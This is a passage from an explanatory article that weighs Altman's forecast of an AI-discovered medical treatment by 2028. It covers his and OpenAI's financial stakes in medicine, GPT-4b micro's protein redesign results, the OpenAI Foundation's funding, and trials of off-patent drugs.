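In its weakest form, the forecast is nearly certain to come true, because AI had already achieved it. The forecast is interesting only with conditions that Altman didn't state. The condition that best fits his reasoning from mathematics is that a general-purpose model, rather than specialized drug-design software, comes up with the central idea. None of the drugs in trials discussed here clearly meets that condition. A candidate that did would be significant in 2028 even if no patient had taken it.

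### Altman's stake in medicine

MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Altman had invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a startup that wants to add ten years to healthy human life. OpenAI, which has also worked with Retro, announced in August 2025 that GPT-4b micro, a small model trained to work with proteins, had redesigned some of the proteins that scientists use to turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory tests, the new versions raised markers of this change more than 50-fold. This is a useful improvement to a laboratory method, but there is no evidence yet from patients.

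The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, has far larger sums to spend. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to two areas: health and curing diseases, and protecting society from the risks of AI. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so optimism about AI in medicine could raise the company's value and with it the money available for medical research.

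These interests give Altman a reason to talk up AI's medical promise. They also give him some power over whether the forecast comes true, while he has no such power over the demand for coders. OpenAI can use its models to search for treatments for a disease, and the foundation can pay laboratories to test the candidates. Altman told Berman that some basic scientific findings should be public even when they could make money, according to EconoTimes. If OpenAI follows that principle, outside researchers could check its candidate treatments sooner.

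The foundation's money might make the most difference for old drugs. A company that pays for a trial of a pill whose patent has expired can rarely earn the cost back, because competitors can sell the same pill, but a foundation doesn't have to. It could use an AI model to pick the most promising existing drugs, then pay for trials in diseases where doctors see results within weeks or months. This is the most likely way for a new project to have evidence from patients by October 2028.
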